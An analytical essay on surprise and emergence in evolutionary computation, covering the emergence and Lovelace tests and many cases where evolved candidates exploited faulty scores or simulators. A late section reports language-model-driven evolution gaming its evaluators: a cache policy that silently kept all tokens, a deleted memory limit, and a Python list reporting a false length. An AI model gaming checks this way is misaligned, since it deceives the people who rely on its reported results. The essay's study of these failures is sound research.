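*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) applied the test to robots that evolve behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and following walls. L1 consists of sensor readings and motor actions, and L2 consists of the behaviours. Designers usually write the fitness function in L2 terms, because they know what they want the robot to do, but they leave it to the search to find how motor actions can produce that behaviour. Ronald and Sipper concluded that evolved robots pass the test.

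That is too generous a verdict on evolved robots in general. If evolution produced a controller that sought walls and avoided obstacles, an observer who knew this could deduce the wall-following as easily as in Steels's robot, so each evolved behaviour has to be judged separately.

The elbow-walking robot would probably fail the emergence test. L1 describes the movements of its joints, L2 includes "walks without using its feet", and the link between the two was obvious to the team once they saw the gait. Thompson's circuit would probably pass, because he got the behaviour he wanted but found it hard to explain how the components produced it. The test therefore picks out different cases from Lehman and colleagues' definition of surprise, because it depends on what an informed person still finds hard to explain after seeing the result rather than on what someone expected beforehand.

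### Three grades of surprise

Ronald and Sipper distinguish three grades of surprise, modelled on the known, the known unknown and the unknown unknown. They illustrate the first two with invented stories about an engineer.

In the first story, an engineer has to paint lines on an office floor for a robotic mail cart to follow. The client wants the cart to visit certain areas on every round, avoid getting stuck, and leave people room to walk. The engineer translates these wishes, which are in L2, into a track layout in L1, and can predict what the cart will do from geometry and experience with such carts. Ronald and Sipper call this *unsurprise*, and conventional engineers aim for it.

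The client then asks for a robot that clears rubbish from the research department at night. The engineer evolves one that, in tests, disposes of 72% of the items it finds. The client is delighted, but the engineer can't fully explain the robot's strange paths across the floor in terms of its sensors and motors. If the client moves to another building or changes the rules for disposal, the engineer can only evolve the robot again. This is *unsurprising surprise*, which Ronald and Sipper compare to planning your own surprise birthday party. The engineer doesn't understand the robot, but expected not to, and the surprise stays within known limits.

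*Surprising surprise* leaves people completely taken aback. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), write that a truly new form of artificial life would cause it, but that nobody had yet created one. They say it is almost always nasty in engineering. In another of their invented stories, a neural network recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer works out that the lighting is different, but can't explain the failure in terms of the network's artificial neurons. Because no theory defines the conditions in which such products are safe, Ronald and Sipper recommend very rigorous testing.

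An "unsurprising surprise" is possible because people can expect a surprise without knowing what it will be. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, as saying it "should come as no surprise" that systems left to improve by playing against themselves discover things unknown to humans. In 2016 one of AlphaGo's moves had shocked Go players so much that some thought the operator had made a mistake. Similarly, an experienced researcher might be 90% sure that a project will produce something odd, while giving each particular oddity less than a 1% chance or not thinking of it at all.

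Ronald and Sipper's grades combine how far a result differed from expectations with how well anyone can explain it, though the two can vary separately. The rubbish robot performs acceptably, but nobody understands it. The face scanner's failure was a shock, although the change in lighting explains at least part of it. Someone reporting a surprise should say which kind they mean.

### Does it matter that the test depends on the observer?

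The same flocking program passed the emergence test in 1987 and arguably failed it in 1999, although nobody had changed its rules. That is odd if emergence is a property of the system. An observer who is slow to see what a program's rules lead to would also find emergence almost everywhere.

Ronald and colleagues accept that the diagnosis depends on how sophisticated the observer is, but reply that there is always an observer because people build artificial systems to watch them. This justifies using the test to study surprise, which requires an observer. The test is less convincing as an account of emergence, because the simulated birds would flock the same way on an unattended computer. Weak emergence is the better concept for that purpose because it depends on whether the behavior can be derived without simulation, regardless of whether anyone is surprised.

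A claim can involve an observer and still be factual. Whether a star is visible to the naked eye depends on the star, the eye and the sky, but people can agree on the answer once they specify all three. Likewise, others can check a claim that a link is "not obvious to an experienced programmer who has read the code and thought about it for an hour". Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, had already offered a definition that makes the observer's role explicit. Ronald and colleagues suggest a version of their test in which observers record their expectations in advance, which would make the verdicts much easier to compare.

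The bird example also shows a flaw in the third clause. According to that clause, people are surprised because they don't see the causal link, but they can stop being surprised and still not see it. Computer-graphics artists have watched so many simulated flocks that they expect the birds to flock, but many of them probably couldn't explain how three steering rules make a flock part and reunite.

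Sipper (2013), in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"*, seems to treat the missing link as more important. He lists bloat as an emergent phenomenon in genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs. Bloat is the tendency of evolved programs to grow longer without a matching gain in fitness. Specialists have known about it for years, so it would fail the test, as the birds would, if familiarity were enough to fail.

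### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci set a higher standard in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They were dissatisfied with the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, because it encourages programmers to build systems that merely trick people. According to Research & Development World, a program passes their Lovelace Test if it produces a creative item and its designer cannot explain how it did so. The item also has to be valuable, novel and surprising. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) states in its discussion of the test that "surprising results do not equate to creativity."

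The Lovelace Test is harder to pass than the emergence test. If the link between L1 and L2 were far from obvious but the designer could explain it after a month of work, the system would pass the emergence test but fail the Lovelace Test. The elbow-walking robot fails the Lovelace Test because its designers could explain the gait as soon as they saw it.

Whether an evolved program passes the Lovelace Test depends on what counts as an explanation. In Avida, Lenski's team could trace an organism that computed EQU back to the first program, mutation by mutation. If such a complete record counts as an explanation, hardly any program can pass, because the designer can nearly always rerun it and log each step. If an explanation has to be short enough for a person to understand, some useful but complicated programs will pass, though they may fail later, once someone writes a better analysis tool.

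According to Research & Development World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl made a related complaint that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his alternative, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets constraints for the program to meet and doesn't have to judge whether the result is surprising. This makes the test easier to administer, but the outcome no longer depends on whether the designer can explain the result.

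## Surprises that reveal a fault in the task

Many surprising results are exploits, which are candidates that score well through a fault in the evaluator. The fault may be in the score, which a candidate can raise without doing what the designer wanted, or in the simulator or physical apparatus, which permits something its builders thought impossible. To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the candidate would still score well if the simulator or apparatus behaved exactly as its builders believed. Sims's falling towers would, since a real tower also picks up speed as it falls, so the fault was in his score.

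### Scores that miss the intention

Sims had scored his creatures on average ground speed, and some of his towers somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. He had deliberately allowed a wide range of bodies. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) notes that variable-length genomes can extend the possible results beyond a space of fixed dimensions, and very tall bodies were among those results. Lehman and colleagues report that he fixed the problem by letting each body settle under gravity before measuring its movement, so that a tower fell before scoring began and gained nothing from the fall.

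Falling over also helped creatures in a different task. When Sims made pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube, some evolved to be extremely tall and fell onto the cube before their opponents could reach it. To discourage this, he made taller creatures start further back and again let each body settle before the contest began.

#### Krcah's jumpers

In the late 2000s Peter Krcah used another simulator to evolve creatures that would jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the results were what he wanted, creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But occasionally a run produced a tall tower that stood still. Its centre of gravity was high from the start, so it scored well without jumping.

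Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. But some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers, which surprised him until he watched them move. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the block Krcah was measuring, swung high into the air.

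The table calculates both scores from invented sizes. In these examples, the jumper and the tower have their centres of gravity halfway up, and the third creature's heavy head puts its centre of gravity at 60 cm.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest point reached by the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm jumper that rises 7 cm | 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm | 7 cm |
| 40 cm tower that stands still | 20 cm | 0 cm |
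| Head on a 70 cm pole that somersaults | 60 cm | 65 cm |

The second score fails because it follows one block, chosen at the start, and ignores where the rest of the body is. A better score would find the lowest point of the whole body at each moment and take the greatest height that this point ever reaches:

score = max over time of (min over blocks of height)

The jumper would still get 7 cm. The tower would get zero. The somersaulting creature would get close to zero, because its head is on or near the ground while its foot is in the air.

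#### GenProg's empty list

A score based on tests can have the same fault. GenProg, a system from 2009, repairs faulty programs by evolving them. The user writes tests for correct behaviour, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order.

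A test of this kind compares each number with the next one. The output 3, 1, 2 fails because 3 comes before 1, but an empty list passes because it has no neighbouring numbers to compare. The researchers presumably assumed, as a human programmer would, that a sorting program returns the numbers it receives. The fix is to also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computation. Some evolved programs then slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these programs stayed within the limit but never produced output. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases they describe.

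### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once there is pressure to improve it. Lehman and colleagues apply the law to fitness functions, and Krcah's first score shows how it works. For an upright creature of height h that jumps a distance j, with its centre of gravity halfway up, the score is

h/2 + j

Among creatures of the same height, only the jump affects the score, so the score ranks them correctly. But two extra centimetres of height raise the score as much as one extra centimetre of jump, and they are much easier to evolve. A single mutation can lengthen a block, whereas a better jump requires a body and a controller that work together. Selection on the score can therefore favour height, which makes the score a poor measure of jumping.

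The sorting tests had a similar fault. When a person has tried to write a sorting program and its output is always in order, the program very likely works. GenProg searches a much larger set of programs, including many that nobody would write. A small edit can produce a program that returns nothing, which passes the same tests.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, which takes effect sooner when the search can easily reach an exploit. Most of Krcah's creatures really jumped under his first score. A misspecified fitness function can therefore produce good results for many runs, so good results are poor evidence that it is sound.

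Repairing the score can also lead selection to favor a different exploit. Charles Ofria saw this in Avida when he tried to stop organisms from replicating faster so he could study how they cope with high mutation rates. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test, and the survivors had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

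Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, but that only partly worked. Organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that speed up replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He was then measuring the replication rate he wanted to control directly, instead of sampling it in a separate test.

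### Simulators that permit the impossible

Sims also evolved creatures to swim, and some of them swam at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator advanced time using Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but when parts moved fast, the errors accumulated and gave the creature energy that its joints had not supplied.

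A weight on a frictionless spring illustrates how this can happen. The example is a standard textbook one, not Sims's code. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity, ω the rate at which it oscillates (in radians per second) and Δt the time step. The simplest form of the method, explicit Euler, calculates

new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. If we put the new values into that formula, the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves

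new energy = old energy × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

With ωΔt = 0.1, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01, so after 100 steps the weight has about 2.7 times its original energy. If it oscillated five times as fast with the same time step, it would gain 25% per step and have more than nine times its original energy after ten steps. Faster motion gains more spurious energy, so a search that selects for speed will favour parts that twitch quickly.

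Shorter steps reduce the error but don't remove it. If Δt is a tenth as long, simulating the original weight over the same period takes 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies its energy by 1.0001. The total gain is then about 11% instead of 170%.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. Even the stricter jumping score suggested above would have rewarded this, because the whole body did leave the simulated ground. Fixing the score can't help when the simulator gets the physics wrong. After Sims patched the bugs, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

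Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem in their 2013 work on soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. This shortcut made the accuracy of the physics depend on the number of cells, which the genome controlled. Creatures with only a few cells evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells upwards, and the repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

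#### Feldt's aircraft brake

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve the control software for a system that brings aircraft to a halt as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software slows it down by varying the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The software had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations to evolve a good controller, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

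Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The controllers were producing forces too large for the simulator to store correctly. A computer stores many numbers in a fixed amount of memory, and a value that is too large can overflow and wrap round to zero. In a 16-bit format that holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, for example, 65,536 becomes 0. (Feldt's simulator may have used a different format.) The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft, and the controller got a perfect score for something that would have torn a real aircraft apart.

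A wider number format, or a check that rejects any value outside the format's range, would remove this fault. Feldt also drew the more general lesson that people can use evolutionary algorithms to look for bugs on purpose, since these algorithms can expose bugs their users didn't know about. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers later recognised his work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to problems in software development.

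### An oscillator that was really a radio

Physical apparatus can have faults of this kind even when there is no mistake in its physics. Paul Layzell and Jon Bird set out to evolve an oscillator, an electronic circuit that produces a repetitive signal. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, reported that the circuit had turned into a radio receiver and stunned engineers. It picked up a radio signal from its surroundings and output that signal instead of generating its own.

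The target frequency was reportedly 25 kHz and the sampling window 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles. Any outside signal that stayed steady for that long would have given much the same reading as one the circuit generated. The circuit needed an antenna to receive such a signal, and the researchers had not supplied one. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes an account of follow-up tests in which the researchers traced the antenna to a long track on the circuit board. Bird thought a single mutation had probably made the reception possible.

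Layzell and Bird's circuit, like Thompson's, relied on physical effects that nobody had planned for, but Thompson's did the job he wanted. The radio would have stopped working as an oscillator as soon as someone switched off the signal's source. Running the experiment in a shielded box would have removed both the signal and the reward for receiving it.

Bird and Layzell found the mistake more interesting than the oscillator. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, they compare it with how new senses evolve in nature. The small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, evolved from jaw bones, which had evolved from gill arches in fish. In a passage from the paper that appears in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, Bird and Layzell argue that only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct novel sensors. A simulated circuit board would have had no antenna unless its programmer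 had thought to simulate radio waves. Because the apparatus let in something its builders had not allowed for, the experiment failed to produce an oscillator but succeeded as a study of how sensors evolve.

### The same faults in language-model-driven evolution

Dharna and colleagues argue that these failures persist with large modern AI models, which can make them worse. Recent work on evolution driven by language models supports the claim that the failures persist, but it is less clear that they always take a more sophisticated form.

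#### A compression program that compressed nothing

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that save memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores data for every token in a key-value cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. Each program, called an eviction policy, decides which tokens' data to discard. The team scored each policy by the model's accuracy when using it on RULER, a set of tasks that mostly involve finding information in long texts. They expected the policies to meet the required level of compression and to differ in how much accuracy they lost.

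Two of four runs produced policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the cache and scored 95.6 on the full benchmark. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The team thought the two scores were suspiciously close, checked which tokens the policies kept, and found that they kept all of them.

The fault came from a few missing characters. The original code ranked the tokens with a function that returns all their positions, arranged so that the best k come last, and then took the last k. In both exploits, the language model's edit had dropped the part that took the last k. If a text has six tokens and the policy should keep two, the original code returns two positions and the edited code returns six. The surrounding program kept every position it received, and the evaluator did not count them.

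The team fixed the evaluator to require the number of tokens kept to match the budget exactly, and to treat any violation as invalid output instead of giving it a low score. They also restored the missing code in the two policies and tested them again at 88% compression. The scores of these supposed breakthroughs fell to 68.2 and 27.0. On the same test, an existing method called ChunkKV scored 69.2, and the team's best policy, from another run, scored 84.6.

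The language model may not have intended an exploit. Leaving out a few characters is a common programming mistake, and selection would have kept the result whatever the reason for the edit.

#### Balancing a load by ignoring most of it

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used similar systems on ten problems in computer engineering. One was to balance the work inside a large language model that consists of many smaller networks, called experts. Some experts are much busier than others, so the program makes copies of the busy ones and spreads all the copies over a set of processors. Part of the score was the average load per processor divided by the highest load on any one processor, which is 1 when the balance is perfect.

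One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. To illustrate how this can raise the balance, suppose four processors have loads of 60, 20, 10 and 10. The average is 25 and the balance is 25/60 ≈ 0.42. If the program ignores every expert except one and splits that expert's work equally among the processors, the balance rises to 1, but most of the language model is missing. The researchers had assumed that a program for placing experts would place all of them, and they fixed this by requiring at least one copy of each.

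Other candidates in the same study removed a constraint directly. In a task about assigning models to processors, the language model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In a task about sending data between cloud providers, a candidate cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite the whole file than when it could edit only a marked section. They recommend starting with restricted edits, which cannot delete a limit outside that section.

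#### A list with a false length

AlphaEvolve does not let candidates modify the evaluation function, but this does not fully protect the evaluation. One mathematician in a study by Bäuerle and colleagues said that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." In Python, which these experiments use, a program can define its own kind of list and set the length it reports. An evaluator that checks how many points are in such a list can get 600 when there are three.

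The candidate left the evaluation function intact but changed what one of the function's instructions did. The mathematician had presumably never thought that length needed checking. An evaluator could avoid this exploit by copying the results into an ordinary list before counting them.

This exploit depends on knowing how Python handles lists, so a search that flips bits in a string could hardly have produced it. Bäuerle and colleagues say exploits in AlphaEvolve can be particularly ingenious because a language model writes the changes. Cutting characters from the cache program took no ingenuity, and GenProg could have made the same kind of cut in 2009. Language models seem to have added new kinds of exploit without removing the old simple ones.

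### A fault with two possible repairs

A bad score is harder to distinguish from a faulty simulator when the simulator calculates the score. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. They used a well-tested model of the energy between carbon atoms as the fitness function. The search returned very low-energy arrangements in which all the atoms occupied the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed such arrangements.

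The fault was in the simulator, judging by the question at the start of this section. If the energy model had been right at every distance, atoms piled on one point would have scored terribly. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions, which is also reasonable, since the energy model was the fitness function. The team could have fixed the simulator by correcting the energy model at very short distances, or the fitness function by adding a penalty for atoms that share a position.

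These repairs would have different effects. A penalty for sharing a position leaves the energy model wrong, so the search could move the atoms a tiny distance apart and still get an impossibly low energy. Correcting the model would fix the energies at all short distances. That is a good reason to call this a simulator fault, whichever heading the case appears under. But one correction may not be enough. The physicists patched the model, the next run produced low-energy results that violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

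In one of the GenProg experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare, the fitness function gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. The researchers could have stopped the exploit by repairing either the apparatus, so that programs couldn't delete the files, or the score, so that a missing file counted as a failure. The exploit needed both faults, so the distinction between them doesn't identify a single cause here. It is still useful as a checklist, since a careful researcher would fix both.

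### Expecting exploits without expecting this one

People who use evolutionary algorithms have long known that exploits occur. In 1994 Sims warned that any bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", a line that Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming. Yet in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points visitors to video outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". Sims published the warning after running his experiments, so it doesn't show what he expected beforehand, even though this looks like the unsurprising surprise that Ronald and Sipper describe.

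Lehman and colleagues say that exploits of bugs surprise researchers almost by definition, because researchers are often unaware of the bugs. That is mostly right, but other people may know about them. In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg applied an evolutionary algorithm to the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and the algorithm exploited two bugs. One let the player lure an enemy off the platform, fall with it and collect the points without losing a life. That bug turned out to be known already, so someone familiar with the game's bugs could have predicted the exploit. The other made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million, when the previous record was about 24,000. Apparently nobody could have predicted that exploit, since even developers of the original game had not known about the bug.

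AlphaEvolve is a better test of whether knowing about exploits in general removes the surprise. Its developers collected many common patterns that lead to exploits and gave them to an AI reviewer that checks each experiment before it starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the reviewer was good at catching these patterns, but exploits, which they call "notoriously hard to foresee," still often emerged during runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." This person knew about exploits in general and still believed a particular false result, so discovering the exploit contradicted a real expectation.

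Poudel's team, by contrast, doubted the score of 95.6 before they knew what was wrong with it, so learning that it was false can't have surprised them much. The explanation was not very unusual either, since GenProg's sleeping programs had also avoided a task by doing nothing. Anyone who remembered those could have put "discards nothing" on a list of exploits to check for. An exploit that relies on a list giving a false length would have been much harder to guess.

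So exploits can still surprise people who expect them, but the surprise is narrower than it was for Krcah or Feldt. These people already know that loopholes exist, but can be surprised by a specific loophole or about a specific score that someone had believed. How often this happens is unknown, because none of these teams reported listing beforehand the exploits they thought possible.

Even a correct guess about the kind of exploit may not prevent it. After the first exploits, Poudel's team narrowed the section of code that the language model was supposed to edit, partly to keep the model from changing the code around it. They then started a much longer run. The software marked the section's boundaries but did not reject edits outside them, and at iteration 1,264 the model changed the surrounding code and produced another exploit.

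## Working designs that the authors did not foresee

Some unexpected results do what the designer wanted, and Lehman and colleagues call these "legitimate solutions". Unlike an exploit, a legitimate solution remains useful after someone repairs the evaluator. The elbow-walking robot's gait, for example, would still be useful in a better simulator. Deciding whether a result is legitimate requires knowing what the designer wanted, including the conditions in which the design has to work.

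### An organism that counted its steps

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, used Avida to study how memory evolves. Each digital organism had its own grid with a trail of food to follow. It could sense whether the cell beneath it held food, a signal to turn left or right, or nothing, so it could detect the end of the trail only by stepping off it. Each new trail cell doubled the organism's bonus, and each step into an empty cell cancelled one doubling. The team therefore thought the best strategy was to walk the whole trail, take one step past the end and stop.

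The team ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms. One population evolved an organism that did exactly this on trails with left turns but never left the trail on those with right turns. Nobody had thought staying on the trail was possible. They traced the organism's program instruction by instruction and found that it was counting its steps.

The counter used two numbers. One instruction stored its own position in the genome, 128, as the first number. Each pass through a loop then moved the organism forward one cell and added one to the second number, which started at 1. After 127 steps the two numbers matched and the loop ended. The organism turned round and walked back along the trail while it finished copying itself. Lehman and colleagues simplify this when they write that the organism stopped exactly at the trail's end.

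The count of 127 worked because both right-turn trails had 127 steps after the third turn, which the team had not intended. The organism's ancestors had the loop long before they had the right number. Around generation 9,625 of about 11,200, a mutation inserted one extra instruction earlier in the genome, which pushed the key instruction to position 128.

Grabowski and colleagues then tested the organism on unfamiliar trails. When they lengthened a right-turn trail, the organism turned back before the end. On a longer right-turn trail with a different layout, it walked to the end but never left the counting loop, so it failed to reproduce. On a new left-turn trail, it went the wrong way at the first turn.

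This is still a working design, because the organism collected all the food without leaving the trail, and the team wanted organisms that used memory to do that. But it works only on trails much like those it evolved on. Anyone who wanted a general trail-follower would have to reject it, or test candidates on trails of many different lengths.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. They wanted to know whether evolution would find the textbook design, which connects each light sensor to the wheel on the opposite side so that the robot steers toward the brighter side. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided circles, and some reversed into it. According to Lehman and colleagues, spinning also worked at higher motor speeds, where the textbook design failed, and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

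A surprising design may simply be the most common one that works. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible genomes produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the textbook behaviour, which needed a delicate balance. They could have discovered this before the run by testing a few hundred random genomes.

### Thompson's circuit

Thompson's evolved circuit is harder to judge, because it did exactly what he asked but depended on where it evolved. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the experiment, which he presented at a conference in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical function and pass signals to its four neighbours. Evolution could use only the cells in a 10 × 10 corner.

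The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. A cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do it.

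Each genome was a string of 1,800 bits, and the population was 50. The computer loaded each genome onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It measured the circuit's total output during each burst, and the fitness was proportional to

|k₁ × (total output for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output for the 10 kHz bursts)|

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, small measurement effects gave such circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier version of the score, based only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed because small improvements did not raise it.

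Each evaluation took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best random circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit essentially copied its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was a set of waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

#### Cells with no connection to the output

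Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. He first removed from the diagram every cell with no route to the output, which left about half of them. Next he held cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary.

Thompson had already removed some of the 32 cells from the diagram. They had no path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse, slightly for most of them (with stray pulses, for example) but severely for one. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

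Thompson and his colleagues later found that the circuit could classify a single pulse by its length and that it settled on an answer within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. But every internal signal they managed to observe was static during the pulse, so they could not tell how the circuit stored the length.

Lehman and colleagues describe the circuit's success as "a hoped-for result, and not truly surprising in itself". Thompson did expect it to work, though the sceptics should have been surprised. Thompson was surprised by how few cells the circuit needed and which ones they were.

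#### Other temperatures and other chips

During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31°C, plus or minus 5°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones was unsteady a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature.

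Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, evolution had restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Xilinx discontinued this family of chips soon afterwards, and other makers kept the format of their configuration files secret. Work of this kind largely stopped until engineers reverse-engineered a newer chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four copies of that chip in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of almost 6%. Modern chips of the same model therefore still differ enough to disrupt a circuit that relies on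 their exact timing. Whitley and colleagues did not repeat the tone experiment, but they evolved a simpler circuit that had to pulse at a set frequency, and its frequency varied by up to 100 Hz.

Whether Thompson's circuit counts as a working design depends on the purpose. It succeeded for Thompson, who wanted to find out what evolution could do if it was free to use all the physics of the chip. It failed as a design for manufacture, which would need one configuration that works on thousands of chips. To add that requirement to the evaluator, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures, so that selection would favour circuits that work on all of them.

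### NASA's evolved antenna

The engineers Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites that measured the Earth's magnetic field. Unlike Thompson, the engineers had a full list of requirements from a customer.

The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide, and weigh less than 165 grams. It needed a minimum signal strength in every compass direction at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical. It also had to limit the power reflected back into the transmitter, which engineers express as a voltage standing wave ratio. This ratio is 1 when nothing is reflected. The limit of 1.2 for transmitting means that at most ((1.2 − 1)/(1.2 + 1))² ≈ 0.8% of the power is reflected, and the limit of 1.5 for receiving means at most 4%.

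In one of the team's encodings, the genome was a small program for bending wire, with commands to extend the wire by a given length or to turn by a given angle. A simulator calculated how the resulting antenna would radiate. The fitness function multiplied penalties for reflected power and for weak signals in the required directions, and the search minimised the product, so an antenna with a good signal but a poor electrical match still scored badly.

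The first antenna designs had four identical arms. NASA then changed the satellites' orbit, so the antenna also had to work at angles closer to the vertical. The team changed the fitness function and the encoding, and within about a month had a new design, a single wire with several odd bends. It flew in March 2006, and NASA described it as the first evolved hardware in space.

The contractor had designed a conventional antenna with four wires wound into a helix. Hornby and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% for two conventional antennas, 80% for one conventional and one evolved antenna, and 93% for two evolved antennas. They estimate that the evolved design took three person-months and the conventional one five.

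This antenna's shape is weak evidence that the result was surprising, though people usually cite it as the reason. The encoding described wires with arbitrary bends, and the fitness function did not reward symmetry or neatness, so almost any good result would look odd. An engineer could have predicted something like a bent paper clip, even if they could not predict the angles.

Meeting the performance requirements was the purpose of the project, so it is unlikely to have surprised anyone who worked on it. Beating the conventional antenna by such a margin may well have been unexpected, but others could check that only if Hornby and colleagues had recorded a forecast. Their measurements show that the antenna was good, which matters more to the customer.

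### Two public standards

Few teams record their expectations, so it helps to have a standard that doesn't depend on what the authors felt. The two established standards compare a result with what skilled people have done.

#### Human-competitive results

John Koza, the computer scientist who did most to develop genetic programming, proposed eight criteria with his colleagues for calling a machine's result "human-competitive". Meeting one of them is enough. A result qualifies, for example, if it:

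- matches or improves on a patented invention, or could be patented today
- merits publication as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it
- equals or beats the latest human solution to a problem that people have improved on repeatedly
- wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people

These criteria rely on the judgement of people other than the author and outside the field of artificial intelligence. Patent examiners and reviewers for journals in other fields have no particular reason to be impressed that an algorithm did the work. An annual prize for human-competitive results has existed since 2004, and the ST5 antenna was among the first winners.

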